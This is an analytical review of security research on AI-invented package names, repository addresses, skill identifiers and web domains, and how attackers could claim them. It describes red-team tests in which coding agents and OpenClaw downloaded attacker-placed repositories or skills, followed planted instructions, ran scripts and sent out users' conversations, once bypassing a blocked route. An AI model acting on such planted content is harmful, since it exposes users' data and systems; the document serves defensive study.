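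Raj and Sahu also report that about half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. They describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, which would mean that attackers or opportunists had already claimed many of the names small models invent. But 36 of those 90 flags were for PIL, the correct import name for Pillow. The detector checked its list of import names only when PyPI had no package of that name, so it may have flagged correct code.

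In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the names on PyPI and found that all four existed. One belongs to a program that formats plain-text tables and was last updated in November 2012, so its author can't have been trying to exploit language models. A programmer who installs it on a model's advice gets the wrong software, which is a nuisance but not an attack.

When Llama 3.1 8B failed on a prompt, Raj and Sahu passed it to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which failed on 71 of the 85 prompts it received. They take this as a sign that related models invent the same package names, and several invented names did recur. Some of the agreement could be due to detector errors, though, since the detector would wrongly flag the same correct import in both models' answers.

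### How often somebody registers an invented name

Churilov returned to the registries on 7 November 2026, about six months after collecting the answers, and found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were registered. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm had already removed, and two were empty. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect, so more than one package could be malicious.

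The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malware with its own placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. These names are separate from the 2,282, and they don't show that the attackers had used a model. An attacker and a model could both choose the same name because it sounds plausible, or the model could have learned it while the package existed. The names matter because models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware.

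### The accidental publication

Churilov had sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day the list was added by mistake to a public code repository, where it stayed until November. Twenty people or programs downloaded an archived copy, and somebody else's copy of the repository still contains the list.

Churilov used the mistake as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers separate the groups being compared. If publishing a list of invented names helps attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. The best comparison group was the names that exactly four of the five models had invented, which had stayed private. Churilov wrote down the method before checking the registries, and compared names of similar length and frequency.

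None of the 87 published names in this comparison were registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5), so the data give no sign that publication increased registrations. Across all names, 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, or about 1% of each group.

This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. With groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%, so it could easily have missed a doubling or tripling. The publication was also obscure, and a list that circulated among attackers might have a very different effect.

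The published names were the ones Churilov had disclosed to PyPI, and PyPI's rules already barred many of them. If the published names were harder to register than the unpublished ones, that could have hidden an effect.

### An illustrative calculation

Churilov's numbers allow a rough estimate of how often a model would suggest an invented package name that somebody has since registered. This estimate is illustrative and is not one of the paper's results.

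Across the five models, about 4.4% of package mentions were invented. Suppose that people ask for the same things as the test prompts, that all 25 registered packages are available, and that a registered name comes up as often as any other invented name. The share of mentions that meet a registered name is then

0.044 × 25/2,282 ≈ 0.00048

or about 1 in 2,100. For the one name that somebody is known to have registered with malware, it is

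0.044 × 1/2,282 ≈ 0.000019

or about 1 in 52,000. Both numbers count mentions, and a user or agent would still have to install the package.

The weakest assumption is that all invented names are equally common. The average invented name appeared fewer than three times in the data, but the average shared name appeared 26 times. If the malicious name appeared 26 times, it would account for about 1 in 5,600 mentions. The risk from that name was also temporary, because npm removed the malware.

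A small share can still affect many people. If assistants named ten million packages a day, to take an illustrative figure, 1 in 52,000 would be about 190 mentions a day. But these numbers don't show that a programmer who accepts a model's suggestion is likely to install an attacker's package, and most invented names still lead to an error message.

### Empty packages and what their downloads show

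Two researchers have registered harmless packages under invented names to see whether anyone would download them. Lanyado did so in December 2023, after noticing that models kept recommending a Python package that did not exist. Automated programs download almost every new package to copy it or scan it for malware. He published a second package under a meaningless name to estimate how many of his downloads came from these programs.

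Lanyado reported that a package with no content and no advertising received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency*, quoting The Register, gives more than 15,000 for the same test, and the published accounts don't explain the difference.

SecurityWeek attributed the package's downloads to AI recommendations, but *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cautions that their cause is unknown. The invented name was also the name of a real command-line tool that people install through a differently named package. Someone who knew the tool could easily guess the wrong install command without asking a model. Comparing downloads with those of a control package with a meaningless name helps account for scanners, but not for people who guessed the name.

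The false name also spread through written instructions. *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (The Register, 2024) reports that by February 2024, the installation instructions for a research project by the Chinese company Alibaba included it. Anyone who followed them would have added to the count without using a model. Whether or not a model first misled Alibaba's researchers, a mistake in a public document can keep leading people to the same name.

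Charlie Eriksen claimed an invented package name on npm on 14 January 2026, when 237 repositories contained it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the name to an October 2025 update of a GitHub project, which added 47 AI-written skills. Almost all the repositories were copies of that project, so the count mainly measures how often people copied a file rather than how often models invented the name. One user had pasted the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

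The skills told agents to use a command that asks for confirmation, then downloads a package and immediately runs it. Eriksen expects agents to confirm, as most people would. His package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. In his experience, a package that nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and copying services on the first day and none after that. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills.

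He may be right, but a download count doesn't identify the downloader. A person following the same instructions or a scanner returning late could have downloaded the package. There were only 12 downloads after the first day, so a few like these would be a large share of the total. Eriksen found the name by searching public files for packages that did not exist, so we can only infer that a model invented it. That inference is reasonable, because the skills were AI-written and the name combines two real ones.

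Download counts for known malware have the same limits. Durnas describes a malicious npm package, named with a shortened form of a real package's name, that still had 233 downloads a week in early February. She lists AI recommendations as one possible source of the downloads, along with outdated documentation and software that still requires the package.

### Malware whose names look invented

Several security companies have linked real malware campaigns to slopsquatting based on the packages' names. OpenSourceMalware counted more than 700 malicious packages published within 48 hours in the August 2026 npm campaign. The Hacker News (2026) put the total at nearly 800, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) reported 846. The attackers created npm accounts automatically and published a few packages from each.

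OpenSourceMalware's headline calls this slopsquatting, but its report says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. An attacker can use a model to generate hundreds of plausible names without knowing whether any model would recommend them to a programmer. Publishing so many at once looks more like bulk generation than careful observation of what models recommend. Researchers could check by asking models ordinary programming questions and recording whether they suggest these names.

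The same uncertainty applies to PhantomRaven, an earlier npm campaign involving dozens of packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* describes the campaign's package names as exploiting model hallucinations. A package name's resemblance to one invented by a model suggests that the attacker meant to exploit hallucinations, but it can't prove that intent, as Durnas says of Aikido's own examples.

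*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes a near miss, which is the closest thing to a report from a victim. A coding agent reportedly recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn, and an attacker had already registered it with malicious code. The company requires its staff to check packages that an AI suggests, and the engineer did not install this one after seeing that the project was only days old and had almost no downloads. This is a single second-hand account. None of these cases documents someone who installed malware because a model had invented its name, although such a victim might never learn where the name came from.

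## Code repositories and add-ons that AI agents fetch

An agent can fetch a repository or skill from a mistaken address before anyone has looked at it, then use the downloaded text to decide what to do next. That text usually includes setup instructions. A person who finds an odd instruction there can ignore it, but an agent may treat it as part of its task. Written instructions may therefore be enough for an attack, even without code that runs by itself.

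Spira and colleagues tested how often agents go to the wrong address and what they do with the content there. They studied coding assistants that fetch repositories and personal assistants that install skills.

### Why a project's name is not its address

A GitHub repository's address consists of its owner's account name and a project name, and two owners can use the same project name. People tend to remember only the project name, because the owner is often an individual programmer whose account name is unrelated to it. An agent needs both names to download the repository, so if the user gives only the project name, the model has to supply the owner.

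So whereas slopsquatting depends on an invented name, a GitHub user can correctly name a real project and still get a stranger's files.

Spira and colleagues first queried six models directly, without a coding assistant. They asked each model about 15 real projects, 100 times per project, for a total of 9,000 queries. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's list of trending repositories. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The table shows the average share of answers that named the wrong owner.

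| Model | Ten recent projects | Five old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |

Across all six models, the error rate was 92.4% for recent projects and 0.9% for old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

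Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. They say a model gave correct addresses only for projects older than its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a project is missing from that data, the model completes the address with a plausible owner, much as it completes a package name.

Age can't fully explain this, though. GPT-5.2 named the right owner in 45% of its answers for one project, but never for another project several months older. Fame probably matters too, but the study can't separate it from age because each of the old projects had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), while the recent ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. The study did not include old, little-known projects, and models may do badly on those as well.

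A model trained later will probably get more of these ten projects right. But its training data won't include projects released after its cutoff, and a new project often gets the most attention soon after its release. Retraining therefore changes which projects a model gets wrong but doesn't remove the problem.

### How many wrong addresses an outsider could claim

The 92% figure overstates the opportunity for attackers, because many of the wrong addresses named an account that belonged to somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, placed one project under the account of its developer, Anthropic, in all 100 answers. An outsider can't publish there, so an agent using that address would normally get an error. But if the account has a project with the same name, the agent downloads the wrong software without warning. Other answers contained placeholder text where the owner's name should be.

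In 27% of the answers about recent projects (1,602 of 6,000), the model named a nonexistent account that anyone could have opened. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the project.

An attacker also needs the model to give the same address repeatedly. Some models gave the same address for a project more than 90% of the time, while in one case a model gave 91 different addresses in 100 answers. In 26 of the 60 combinations, a single address accounted for more than half of the answers. Some of those addresses, including the one under Anthropic's account, already have owners, so Spira and colleagues go too far in concluding that one registration would catch most requests in each of those combinations.

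As with package names, the models had few available addresses in common. Of the 1,616 distinct addresses the team collected, only 18 were both available and produced by more than one model. But all six models produced the same two of those 18, and each of the two came up about 200 times.

### Coding assistants

The software around a model can make these errors much rarer. Spira and colleagues tested the ten recent projects in two terminal coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI. With Gemini CLI, 82% of the usable addresses were wrong, and 26% of all runs ended at an address an outsider could have claimed. In Cursor CLI, the error rate was 71.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero with Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the difference came from whether the agent searched the web before fetching.

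The wording of the request also mattered, but its effect varied by model. In Cursor CLI, one change of wording raised Gemini 3 Flash's error rate from 12% to 98% across five projects but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 79% to 50%. Users therefore can't rely on a particular phrasing to protect them.

For the end-to-end tests, the team chose another popular recent project, with about 25,000 stars. Models often named a nonexistent account as its owner, so the team opened that account and put a harmless copy of the project there. They then tested six coding assistants, some of them in two configurations, with 20 runs each. The attack counted as successful if the assistant downloaded the wrong repository and then took the action the planted content was designed to trigger. In some tests, that action was running a script. In others, it was using the assistant's own tools to send out information or direct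 the user to a web address.

The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs, depending on the assistant and configuration. GitHub's Copilot Chat downloaded the wrong repository in 7 of 20 runs and followed the planted content in all 7. Another assistant, Windsurf, downloaded it in all 20 runs and followed the content in 13.

Some assistants, notably Gemini CLI and Cline, read the project's notes and continued without further input. Others, including Cursor and Windsurf, first needed an ordinary follow-up request from the user. None refused because of what the files contained, even when the planted text openly addressed AI agents. Spira and colleagues think the decisive failure comes at the download, because the agent then trusts the files as it would the real project's code. In one run, an agent corrected an error in the test script and reran it, though the team did not measure how often this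 happens.

Asking the user for approval may not help much, because the user would see the right project name next to an unfamiliar owner, and the real address often looks like that too. Some assistants don't ask before running certain commands. Cline, for example, by default approved one common way of running scripts.

### What the repository tests leave open

Twenty runs can show that the attack works against several products, but they are too few to rank most of the assistants reliably. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 42% for the lowest result (4 successes in 20 runs) and about 43% to 82% for the highest (13 in 20).

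All the end-to-end tests of coding assistants used the same project, which was unusually favourable to an attacker. Its most common wrong address accounted for 51% to 57% of answers, averaged across models. For the ten recent projects in the main experiment, the most common address averaged between 14% and 35%, and an outsider could not always claim it. An attacker who chose a typical new project would probably receive a smaller share of the requests for it.

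The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the team tested the harmful content. One passage says the team briefly put it in the public repository. The ethics section says the public copy stayed harmless and the team altered the files only after downloading them to its own machine. The list of limitations supports the second account and adds that the experiments did not test GitHub's malware detection. A real attacker would have to get past that detection, although Spira and colleagues cite research in which simple techniques evaded such scanners.

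They also warn that attackers could use this method to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. The experiments make the first step plausible, since agents ran code supplied by an outsider. But the size of a botnet would depend on how long the false repository stayed online and how many people ask agents for a project without giving its owner. The experiments did not measure how many people do this.

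### Skills and their two names

The second set of experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A typical installation can run commands, read files and connect to the internet. Users can add abilities by installing skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills at the time of the study.

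Each skill on ClawHub has a display name for people and a separate identifier for software. Only the identifier has to be unique, and it can look quite different from the display name. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier. In the experiments, it sometimes dropped part of the name and sometimes turned the whole display name into an identifier that looked right but did not exist. Even a user who copies the display name from the marketplace page can therefore get the wrong skill.

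Missing training data may explain the repository errors, but Spira and colleagues attribute the dropped words to ClawHub's installation instructions, which OpenClaw gives to the model with every request to install a skill. They think these instructions lead the model to treat part of the skill's name as generic wording. Clearer instructions might fix this, while a later training cutoff might not.

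In the main skill experiment, the team asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install each of 14 skills ten times. The agent arrived at an unregistered identifier in 127 of the 140 trials (91%) and at the correct one in the other 13.

The 91% comes from 14 skills that the team chose because their names had features that seemed likely to cause confusion, so the rate for a random selection of ClawHub skills could be much lower. Repeated requests for the same skill also usually gave the same result, so the 140 trials provide less information than 140 independent trials would. For 12 of the 14 skills, at least nine of the ten trials went to an unregistered identifier.

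Popular skills can also have confusing names. One of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with about 212,000 installations. The team tried to install it with four models, ten times each, and never got the correct skill. In 38 of the 40 trials, the assistant chose the same unregistered identifier. In the other two, it chose a different existing skill.

The errors also occurred outside OpenClaw. ZeroClaw and NanoClaw are related assistants that can install skills from ClawHub once the user adds the necessary software. In tests of three skills on all three assistants, each running Sonnet 4.6, 85 of 90 trials produced an unregistered identifier.

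Looking a skill up in the marketplace doesn't always correct the mistake. For three of the skills, the real one wasn't in the first ten results of ClawHub's search.

### What the assistants did with a harmful skill

A skill stays installed and can affect later tasks, unlike the repository in the coding tests. In the end-to-end tests, the harmful behaviour started only when the user later asked the assistant to use the skill. In everyday use, days could pass between the mistaken installation and the harm, which would make the cause harder to find.

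The attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 100% across ten configurations and was 100% in seven of them. The team measured the two stages separately and multiplied the success rates. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, OpenClaw selected the false skill in 8 of 10 first-stage trials and followed the harmful content in all 10 second-stage trials, for a combined rate of 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest rate. It always chose the false skill but ran the harmful code in only 4 of 10 trials. It was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to continue. This suggests that inspection by the model can help, though it did not stop GPT-5.4 Codex from sending out the user's conversations all ten times in a separate test.

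The harm behind a 100% success rate also varies between assistants. NanoClaw runs its agent in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and its developers say that the test code never left it. The attacker could still take anything the agent had access to inside the container, including the conversation. ZeroClaw blocked the usual way of sending data out, but the agent sent it by another route.

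These tests share several limits with those on repositories. The samples were small because the researchers ran every trial by hand. Each trial began with a new assistant in its default configuration, without the memories and settings a regular user builds up. The skills that the team published on ClawHub were working copies of the originals, so anyone who installed one by mistake got the functions they wanted. The team tested the harmful versions only on its own machine, so it did not find out whether they would have passed the scans that ClawHub says block malicious releases. Spira and colleagues cite a separate investigation that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, but this does not show that the attackers relied on confused names.

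### When the published instructions are wrong

An agent can also reach an unclaimed name by following its instructions correctly. The package name that Charlie Eriksen of Aikido claimed is an intermediate case, because a model probably invented it but published skills spread it. In August 2026, reports described a similar problem in ordinary software documentation, where no model had to invent a name.

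The documentation was in llms.txt files. Jeremy Howard proposed this convention in September 2024 to let websites provide information to language models and agents, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*. A software company can use the file to describe its product and explain how to install it, so that an agent doesn't have to read the full documentation. Common Crawl, which archives large parts of the web, analysed 584,107 of these files from July 2026 and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. Many site owners may therefore never have checked what their file contains.

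Researchers at Pandex examined 8,565 llms.txt files and found 237 references to wrong or outdated names, according to *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* in Tom's Hardware. TechRadar reports that 120 web domains were affected.

Some references contained typos. Others pointed to packages that no longer existed, had moved, or had not yet been released. The packages were in six registries, including npm and PyPI. The files also pointed to expired web domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services. In each case, an outsider who claimed the name could control what an agent received when it followed the company's own instructions.

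In these cases, the company published the wrong name and the agent copied it accurately, so the mistakes are not hallucinations. A model that never hallucinated would make the same mistakes, and so would a person following the instructions by hand. Checking the name against the official documentation wouldn't help, because the error is in the documentation. The publisher has to correct the file or claim the missing name.

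Pandex tested the risk by publishing harmless packages that contacted its server when they ran. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came four minutes after the packages went live, and that the code ran in agents at Fortune 500 companies. According to TechRadar, the tools that installed such code included Claude, Codex and Hermes. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese article *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, describes the same research slightly more cautiously, saying that the first case was reportedly an environment inside a Fortune 500 company.

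A signal from running code is better evidence than a download count. But a fast first signal proves little by itself, because some security tools run new packages in isolation to see what they do, and they can start soon after publication. Knowing which company and tool ran the package is therefore more informative than knowing that the first signal took four minutes.

The number of faulty files is also a poor guide to how many agents will read them. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* suggests that most faulty references would never reach an agent. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, used server logs and traffic from many kinds of sites. Agents may consult software documentation more often than the average site's llms.txt file, because they need it to install software.

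Pandex found that an attacker had already claimed one of the referenced names and published real malware under it. 三村 identifies the malware as an npm package.

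## Invented web addresses

A made-up web address is dangerous only if an outsider can take over the part that doesn't exist. *ClaimMirage* (2026) describes the usual parts of a site's name. The ending, such as .com, is the top-level domain. The ending and the label just before it form the registrable domain, which a person or company pays to hold. The holder can add labels in front to create subdomains, such as one for a help site. Whatever follows the slash after the site's name points to a particular page.

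If a model gets the domain right but invents a page, the visitor sees an error message from the real site. If it invents a subdomain, the browser usually finds nothing, and only the domain's owner can create the missing site. But if nobody has registered the domain, almost anyone can buy it and create whatever page or subdomain the model named.

Some sites, such as GitHub, are exceptions because they let strangers publish under a shared domain. Domains also lapse when their holders stop paying, and a model may keep giving an address it learned while the site was running. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini referred programmers to a lapsed domain once associated with an npm package. The package still had 433 downloads a week, and the domain was for sale.

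### Answers to ordinary questions

In July 2025, Netcraft, a company that detects phishing sites and has them taken down, published an early measurement in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Researchers asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, in the words an ordinary customer might use. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (site names, including any subdomain) on 97 domains.

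Of the 97 domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand and 5 (5%) to unrelated businesses. The other 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive. Parked domains are already registered but show only a placeholder page, so probably fewer than 28 were available to register.

Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they can't support its conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to a site the brand doesn't own. If a model answers the same question ten times, giving the right domain nine times and a wrong one once, half of the distinct domains but only a tenth of the answers are wrong. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) added to the confusion by describing the 34% as a share of the 131 hostnames, as Netcraft's summary does.

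The models did worse on credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms than on global brands. Netcraft thinks this is because smaller organisations appear less often in training data. Spira and colleagues give the same explanation for the wrong addresses for recent GitHub projects.

Programming questions seem to produce fewer invented domains. Li and Gao took about 105,000 questions from Stack Overflow, put each to four older models in four wordings, and checked with the domain seller GoDaddy whether the unreachable domains were available. Depending on the model, between 1.67% and 3.35% of domains were invented or had lapsed. Invented package names were far more common in the same study, at 33% to 53%, partly because half the wordings required a package.

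The wording of the request also affected the rate of invented domains. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 0.32% on the plain questions and 4.58% when the request explicitly asked for a package.

A wrong domain in a program can do more lasting damage than a wrong link in a chat. The program may load a script from that domain, or send data to it, every time it runs. Whoever registers the domain then controls the script or receives the data, without anyone having to click a link.

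### Assistants that search the web

Most current assistants can search the web before answering, but they still produce addresses that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten models and research agents gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% didn't load. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

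Google's research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3%. The rate was 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search and 3.5% for OpenAI's research agent. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent working through many steps may blend the patterns of addresses it has seen into new ones, but they had no access to the systems' internal workings. They did not separate invented pages from invented domains, so it might be that an outsider could claim very few of these addresses.

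Law (2025), in *New Study*, used Ahrefs visitor statistics to find that about 1% of the distinct addresses people reached from ChatGPT appeared to be missing pages, compared with 0.15% for Google Search. These addresses were all on working websites whose owners kept statistics, so an outsider generally couldn't claim them. The method can't detect visits to unregistered domains.

In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity login questions. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, but these led to live sites that attackers controlled, not to domains the models had invented. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) describes a test of shopping questions that also concerned existing sites.

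Live search may therefore be replacing one kind of wrong address with another, and Netcraft expects attackers to focus more on manipulating search results than on registering invented names. But Netcraft did not report the number of unregistered domains in its retest, so we can't tell how far the 29% figure from 2025 has fallen.

### Unit 42's larger study

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, covers far more brands and addresses. An AI agent researched 913 global brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about their products, customer portals and services for programmers. The team then gave the prompts to two small, inexpensive models released in April and June 2025, which it identifies only as "mini-class" and "lite-class".

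The adversarial prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a question's premise and supply an address for a service that may not exist. Unit 42 also left out answers that contained no address or in which the model said it didn't know. The results therefore show what these models can be led to invent, and everyday questions would probably produce fewer invented addresses.

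The models gave 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 809,455 (37%) did not exist. The rate was 44.6% for the mini model and 27.5% for the lite model.

Unit 42 found that the model had invented the page in 49.7% of the non-existent addresses, the subdomain in 39.5%, and the domain itself in only 10.8%, or about 87,600 addresses. The last share is probably low because these brands are so well known. Their main domains appear all over the web, so a model has usually learned them. It is less likely to have learned the address of a particular billing page or programming service, so it adds a plausible page or subdomain to the correct domain.

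Pure domain inventions made up 20% of the lite model's non-existent addresses. Going by Unit 42's percentages, the lite model produced more of them than the mini model, even though it invented fewer addresses overall. A model's overall rate of invented addresses is therefore a poor predictor of how many domains an outsider could register.

These shares are hard to reconcile with Unit 42's headline estimate of about 250,000 unregistered domains. The team produced that estimate by taking the registrable domain from every non-existent address and keeping the unregistered ones. But by Unit 42's description, all but 87,600 of those addresses were on domains that were already registered, and 87,600 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains.

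The categories may instead describe the shape of the address, so that an invented subdomain on an invented domain counts as a subdomain error. Unit 42's examples suggest this, since the three addresses it prints for one unregistered domain all have subdomains. If so, the 250,000 could be right, and the 10.8% would understate how many addresses an outsider could take over. The published account doesn't settle which reading is correct, but even the lower one puts the number of registrable domains in the tens of thousands.

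Lowering the temperature did not stop the model from inventing addresses. The share of non-existent addresses was 34.6% at a temperature of 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. As with package names, many invented addresses seem to be the model's most likely output.

Unit 42 also reports that security databases flagged 13,229 of the addresses (0.6%) as malicious. About two thirds of these were associated with malware and 16% with phishing. The figure shows that models sometimes give addresses that are already dangerous, but it is not a count of invented domains that attackers had claimed. A model could have learned a malicious address from its training data, or an attacker could have broken into a legitimate site.

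### Why filters miss new domains

Many browsers and company networks block harmful sites using lists of known bad domains or scores based on a domain's history. Both methods take time, because somebody has to report the site or a security system has to observe enough activity to judge it. Unit 42 points out that a newly registered domain has no history, so these filters have no basis for blocking it.

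In Unit 42's cases, harmful content appeared within hours of a domain's registration, and one attacker had prepared the files on a server before registering the domain. Some attackers delay detection by showing harmless pages to automated scanners or by placing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let only people through, in front of the harmful content.

Any new domain has this advantage, whether a person or a model invented its name. A name that models invent could also bring in visitors without the emails or advertisements that phishing usually depends on, so email filters would have nothing to inspect. For the attack to succeed, a human visitor still has to enter a password or download something, but an AI agent may act on the page on its own.

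Lapsed domains can also get past filters, because they may keep a good reputation from their previous use. The security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*.

### Domains that fraudsters later registered

Unit 42 monitored new domain registrations and describes six cases in which a domain that its models had produced was used in fraud or registered suspiciously.

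| Organisation imitated | Time from the model's answer to registration | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Phishing site that collected payment and identity details |
| National postal service | 51 days | Copy of the official site offering a malicious Android app |
| Sports betting operator | 45 days | Fake login page aimed at Bangladesh |
| Competing betting operator | 40 days | Same registrant as the other betting domain |
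| Regional European bank | 35 days | Somebody had registered the domain before |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the answer | Fake login page aimed at company staff |

Unit 42's summary gives the warning time as 18 to 51 days, but the shortest in the cases it describes is 23 days. The two betting domains are not independent successes, because one person registered both within 18 minutes.

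Unit 42 examines the fake postal marketplace most closely. On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system produced 13 addresses on the domain the fake site would later use, some at the lowest temperature. An attacker registered the domain on 31 March and put up a copy of the marketplace that updated itself from the real one. Victims could enter card details or make bank transfers, while an operator watched through a control panel and used their one-time login codes as they arrived.

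### Coincidence or exploitation

Unit 42 says that criminals are actively exploiting domains that models invent. Its cases support only the narrower claim that fraudsters registered some domains that models had also produced, since the fraudsters may have chosen the names without asking a model.

The marketplace attacker certainly used AI. Unit 42 recovered traces of a coding assistant with the phishing software and says, based on the session logs, that the attacker used it to copy shop pages, write the server code and connect the site to the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 infers that the attacker, like its own system, got the domain from a model's prediction. But it does not report that the attacker asked the assistant for a domain name, and the use of AI to write the site is not evidence that the attacker also used it to choose the domain.

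The names themselves are weak evidence that a fraudster got them from a model, because most combine a brand with an ordinary word. Security researchers call this combosquatting, and *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) cites a long-term study of it from 2017, years before ChatGPT. Real companies name their sites this way too, so a fraudster and a model can both produce the same name by following the usual pattern. Similarly, Spira and colleagues found that all six of their models sometimes used a code project's name as the repository owner's name, which anyone could guess without asking a model.

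A long enough list of plausible names will also contain some that fraudsters choose on their own. Unit 42 estimates 250,000 domains, or about 274 for each brand, but does not report how many were later registered, so there is no way to tell whether six cases is a lot.

For a rough sense of scale, Churilov found that about 1.1% of invented package names had been registered some six months later. The same rate among 250,000 domains would mean

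0.011 × 250,000 = 2,750

registrations. The true number could be much lower, since domains cost money and packages don't. But with anything like that many registrations, a handful of frauds would be unsurprising even if no criminal had consulted a model.

The warning times don't help to identify the cause, because they depend on when Unit 42 happened to ask its questions. If it had asked them a year earlier and received the same answers, the warning times would have been a year longer, although the fraudsters would have done nothing differently.

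The case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates is the hardest to reconcile with the causal claim. A fraudster registered the domain on 1 April 2025 and used it for nearly a year before Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 counts this as support, arguing that people and models "independently converged" on the name. But if so, a fraudster can find such a name without a model's help. The fraudster could have consulted another model in 2025, but nothing published suggests it.

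Unit 42 argues that the models did not learn the malicious domains from training data, because both models came out before anyone registered those domains. But somebody registered the bank's domain two months before the release of the lite model. The model's training data may have ended before then, so this doesn't prove that it had seen the domain. The re-registered European domain raises a similar doubt, since a model could have learned the name from when it was first registered.

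Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells web filtering and other products that the study recommends to readers. This commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the registrations, but it is a reason to want the missing numbers before accepting the strongest interpretation. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, already presents that interpretation as fact, including both the exploitation and the resulting harm.

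### What would settle the question

A comparison group would help most. Before checking any registrations, researchers could match each invented domain with a similar one that has the same brand and ending but that models rarely give. If fraudsters then registered the invented domains much more often, coincidence would be a less convincing explanation. Churilov compared published and unpublished package names in this way.

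Matching would have to account for how obvious a name is, because models and fraudsters are both likely to come up with obvious names. Researchers could ask people to suggest domains for the same brands and exclude the names that people also suggest. Timing could provide stronger evidence. If a new model started inventing an odd name that neither earlier models nor people had suggested, and fraudsters began registering it soon after the model's release, a shared naming habit would be an unlikely cause. A chat history showing that a fraudster had asked for the name would be even more direct evidence.

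None of this would show whether models send victims to the domains. Models could do that even if every fraudster chose a name without a model's help, but Unit 42 describes no victim who reached one of the domains through a model's answer.

An older experiment suggests a way to measure how much traffic an invented web address would attract if someone registered it. In a 2024 article in The Conversation, researchers described "phantom domains", which are unregistered domains that web pages link to by mistake, usually because of a typing error. They found more than 572,000, bought 51 and counted the visitors. Of the 51, 88% received more traffic than similar new domains that had no such links, and some received ten times as many visitors.

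Researchers could run the same test with harmless domains that models invent and compare them with equally new domains that models don't mention. For some visits, they could also see where the link came from, which is how Law identified clicks from AI assistants. An agent that fetches a page directly may leave no such trace, so they would still need the comparison.

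## Web pages written to influence AI search

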